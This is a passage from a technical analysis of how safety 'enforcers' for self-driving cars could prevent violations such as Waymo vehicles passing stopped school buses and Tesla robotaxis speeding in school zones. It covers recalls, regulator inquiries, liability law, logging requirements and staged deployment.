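| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
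| March 25 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall, so the recall was a legal record of the defect and its remedy.

The counts of violations differ because Waymo counted citations that it linked to one fault, while the school districts counted every illegal pass of a school bus that they knew of. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 citations related to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By December 5, the district's count was 20 and Atlanta's public schools had reported six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. An operator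 also needs a count of all known violations, because a count limited to one fault leaves out violations caused by faults it hasn't identified yet.

### A stopped car and a wrong answer

The January 12, 2026 incident happened about eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

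Shortly before 8 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

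The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't state what the assistant could see or how confident the car's software was that the signals were active.

In this incident, in Atlanta, and in the fault behind the recall, the car could slow or stop correctly and then leave too early. A test that only records whether the car stopped would miss the violation. The rule has to cover the whole wait:

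□ ( *stopped for a school bus with active signals* → ( *stopped* U *signals off* ) )

Like the red-light rule, this rule needs the added clause "or the signals stay active to the end" to cover recordings that end while the car is still waiting.

As at a traffic light, the enforcer releases the car only after several images in a row show that the bus's lights are off, its arm is folded in and no child is in the road. If another vehicle hides the bus, the enforcer should keep the car where it is.

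A remote assistant's answer should not be enough to release the car while the enforcer still detects an active signal. Suppose a fleet sends assistants 500 questions a week about buses with active signals, and they wrongly answer that the signals are off 1 percent of the time. Five cars then pass a bus illegally each week. If the car's own detector must also find that the signals are off, and it wrongly does so 5 percent of the time, independently of the assistants, the number falls to one every four weeks. The benefit would be smaller if the assistants and the detector made errors in the same scenes, which could happen because cars send these questions when the scene is hard to interpret.

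When the assistant and the detector disagree, the car can wait while a second assistant looks at live video. A needless wait usually does little harm, since the bus will soon leave. If the bus has broken down with its arm extended, though, the operator needs a procedure that doesn't depend on one person's decision.

An enforcer that checks the final command can block the car from moving off, whether the command came from the driving policy alone or followed a remote assistant's answer. It does not protect against this kind of mistake if remote instructions bypass it.

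### Did the fix work?

NHTSA states in its notice of the November 2026 query that most of the incidents it identified during the first inquiry happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

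The timing of the incidents does not prove that the fix had no effect, because the period after it was longer. If there were 20 violations in the two months before a fix and 30 in the six months after it, 60 percent would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved from 10 to 5. The count can also rise because publicity leads people to report more incidents or because a growing fleet meets more buses. The useful figure is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, which neither Waymo nor NHTSA has given in these public statements.

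The later incidents may also have other causes. A software change that stops the car from making way for a bus would not prevent a remote assistant from giving the wrong answer. A violation puts children crossing the road at risk whatever its cause, so an operator that claims to have solved the problem should count every violation.

The lack of citations since March, which Waymo points to in its reply, is consistent with a real improvement but doesn't show that the violations have stopped. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and somebody has to decide to issue it. Waymo says the first known violation, on September 22, 2025, did not lead to one. The months since March also include the summer break, when far fewer school buses are running.

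Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that he believes the November updates made the cars better than human drivers at this task. He may be right, since five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. But a comparison with humans doesn't give the violation rate, which a buyer needs to judge whether an enforcer makes a car obey the law.

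### Tesla robotaxis in school zones

The October 2026 case against Tesla is at a much earlier stage. On September 23, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review of an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles on October 9. NHTSA's notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists four incidents and no crashes. Three of the incidents come from social media reports supplied with the petition.

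According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026), the agency has 120 days from receiving the petition to accept or reject it, or until about January 21, 2027. It will open a formal investigation only if it accepts the petition. Three videos and one other report can justify a closer look, but they can't show how often the cars speed.

A school-zone limit is harder to enforce than an ordinary one because it often applies only at certain times or while a warning light is flashing. The enforcer needs the boundaries of the zone, the correct local time and a way to detect the warning light. It also has to start slowing the car before the zone begins, because slowing from 35 to 20 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 41 meters, and the car would otherwise be speeding for the first part of the zone.

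### Who has to answer for a violation

In the United States, NHTSA handles vehicle and software defects, while the states write the traffic laws and decide who is cited. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the school district in Austin sent several $300 citations to Waymo itself.

California had no simple way to ticket a car with an empty driver's seat until a law called AB 1777 took effect on July 1, 2026. Police officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is enforced through the department's power over the manufacturer's operating permits, rather than as an ordinary traffic fine.

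In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it does not require perfect compliance. If a person is in charge of the car, the Act generally protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Journeys with no person in charge need a licensed operator. Regulators can fine the companies, order them to correct a problem, or suspend an authorization. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

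UN vehicle rules set conditions for approving a type of vehicle. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this to the approval authority. National law still determines who pays a fine.

None of these rules makes the supplier of a separate enforcer primarily responsible. A company that buys an enforcer will still be responsible for the car, so its contract should specify who updates the enforcer's rules when a law changes and who supplies the records after an incident.

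### What the enforcer should record

On December 3, 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions about the school-bus incidents in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The request is a good guide to what a developer may have to produce. The left column lists some of the agency's requests, and the right column lists what an enforcer would need to record to help answer them.

| NHTSA's request | Record to keep |
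|---|---|
| The software version at the time, including individual updates | Versions of the driving policy, enforcer, rules, numerical settings and map |
| Date, local time and GPS location | The same, using one synchronized clock for every component |
| The time of any request for remote assistance, and video of the assistance | The question, the images shown, the answer and the time of each |
| Video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation until 30 seconds after it | A rolling video buffer that the system saves whenever a selected rule becomes active |
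| Planned paths, predicted movements of others, speeds and acceleration | Detections with their confidence, the policy's command, the active rules, the allowed set, the command sent and the car's response |
| The number of times each vehicle encountered a stopped school bus | Every encounter, including those without an intervention |

A black-box enforcer would need the driving system's supplier to provide the planned path. It should record why it released the car, any moment when no command satisfied all the rules, and any check that finished late.

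The last row is easy to neglect. If the enforcer records only its interventions, the developer can't calculate a violation rate, and the log won't include any bus the enforcer failed to detect. Footage from the buses' own cameras can help find these missed detections.

The developer should keep the numerical records for a long time because a complaint may arrive months after the drive. NHTSA requested complaints and incidents going back three years. At 20 checks a second and 200 bytes per check, a car that drives ten hours a day produces about 53 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Video needs far more space, so the system can limit recordings to the time around relevant encounters.

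A log is also of little use if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A developer should test the whole process by choosing a past drive and checking that staff can retrieve every record from it.

Failing to answer NHTSA fully can cost a company up to $27,874 a day per violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But the company can ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so a buyer should require access to these records in the contract rather than count on seeing them.

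### From silent monitoring to intervention

A developer can run the enforcer in the background on a real car to start collecting these records before letting it control anything. Reviewers then compare its log of proposed corrections with video. They need to check encounters where it proposed no correction as well as those where it did.

This stage measures missed detections, false alarms and delays on real roads, but it can't show what would happen after a correction. If the enforcer would have braked but the car drives on, the rest of the recording doesn't show the effects of braking. The developer has to use simulation and a closed track to test whether corrections leave the car stuck or stopped in a dangerous place.

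During silent monitoring, the enforcer logs violations but does not prevent them, so a safety driver should be ready to intervene. Leaving the enforcer silent is hard to justify once the log shows that it reliably detects a dangerous violation and rarely raises a false alarm.

For school buses, the first intervention could be to keep a stopped car from moving off. This involves no sudden braking, and it targets the early departures in the Waymo incidents, provided that the enforcer detects the bus's signals correctly. The developer can add braking for moving cars later, first with a safety driver and then on a small part of the driverless fleet. The other cars continue with silent monitoring, so the developer can compare the two groups on similar roads over the same period.

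The developer should decide in advance how much evidence each step requires. If each of 100 cars meets two stopped buses per school day, the fleet has 3,000 encounters in 15 school days. If the encounters are independent and the cars commit no violations, this is evidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1 percent.

The operator also needs to decide when to restrict the service. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when students were traveling to and from school. Safety researcher Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused, and that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the software rollout. An operator should have a temporary restriction ready for such a period, for example avoiding streets near schools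 when students are traveling.

The developer should test every new version of the driving policy in simulations of past violations, and then on a small group of cars, before releasing it to the whole fleet. The enforcer can stay active during these tests, but the developer should track how often it intervenes. A sudden increase after an update is a warning that the policy has become worse at following a rule, even if the enforcer still prevents the violations.
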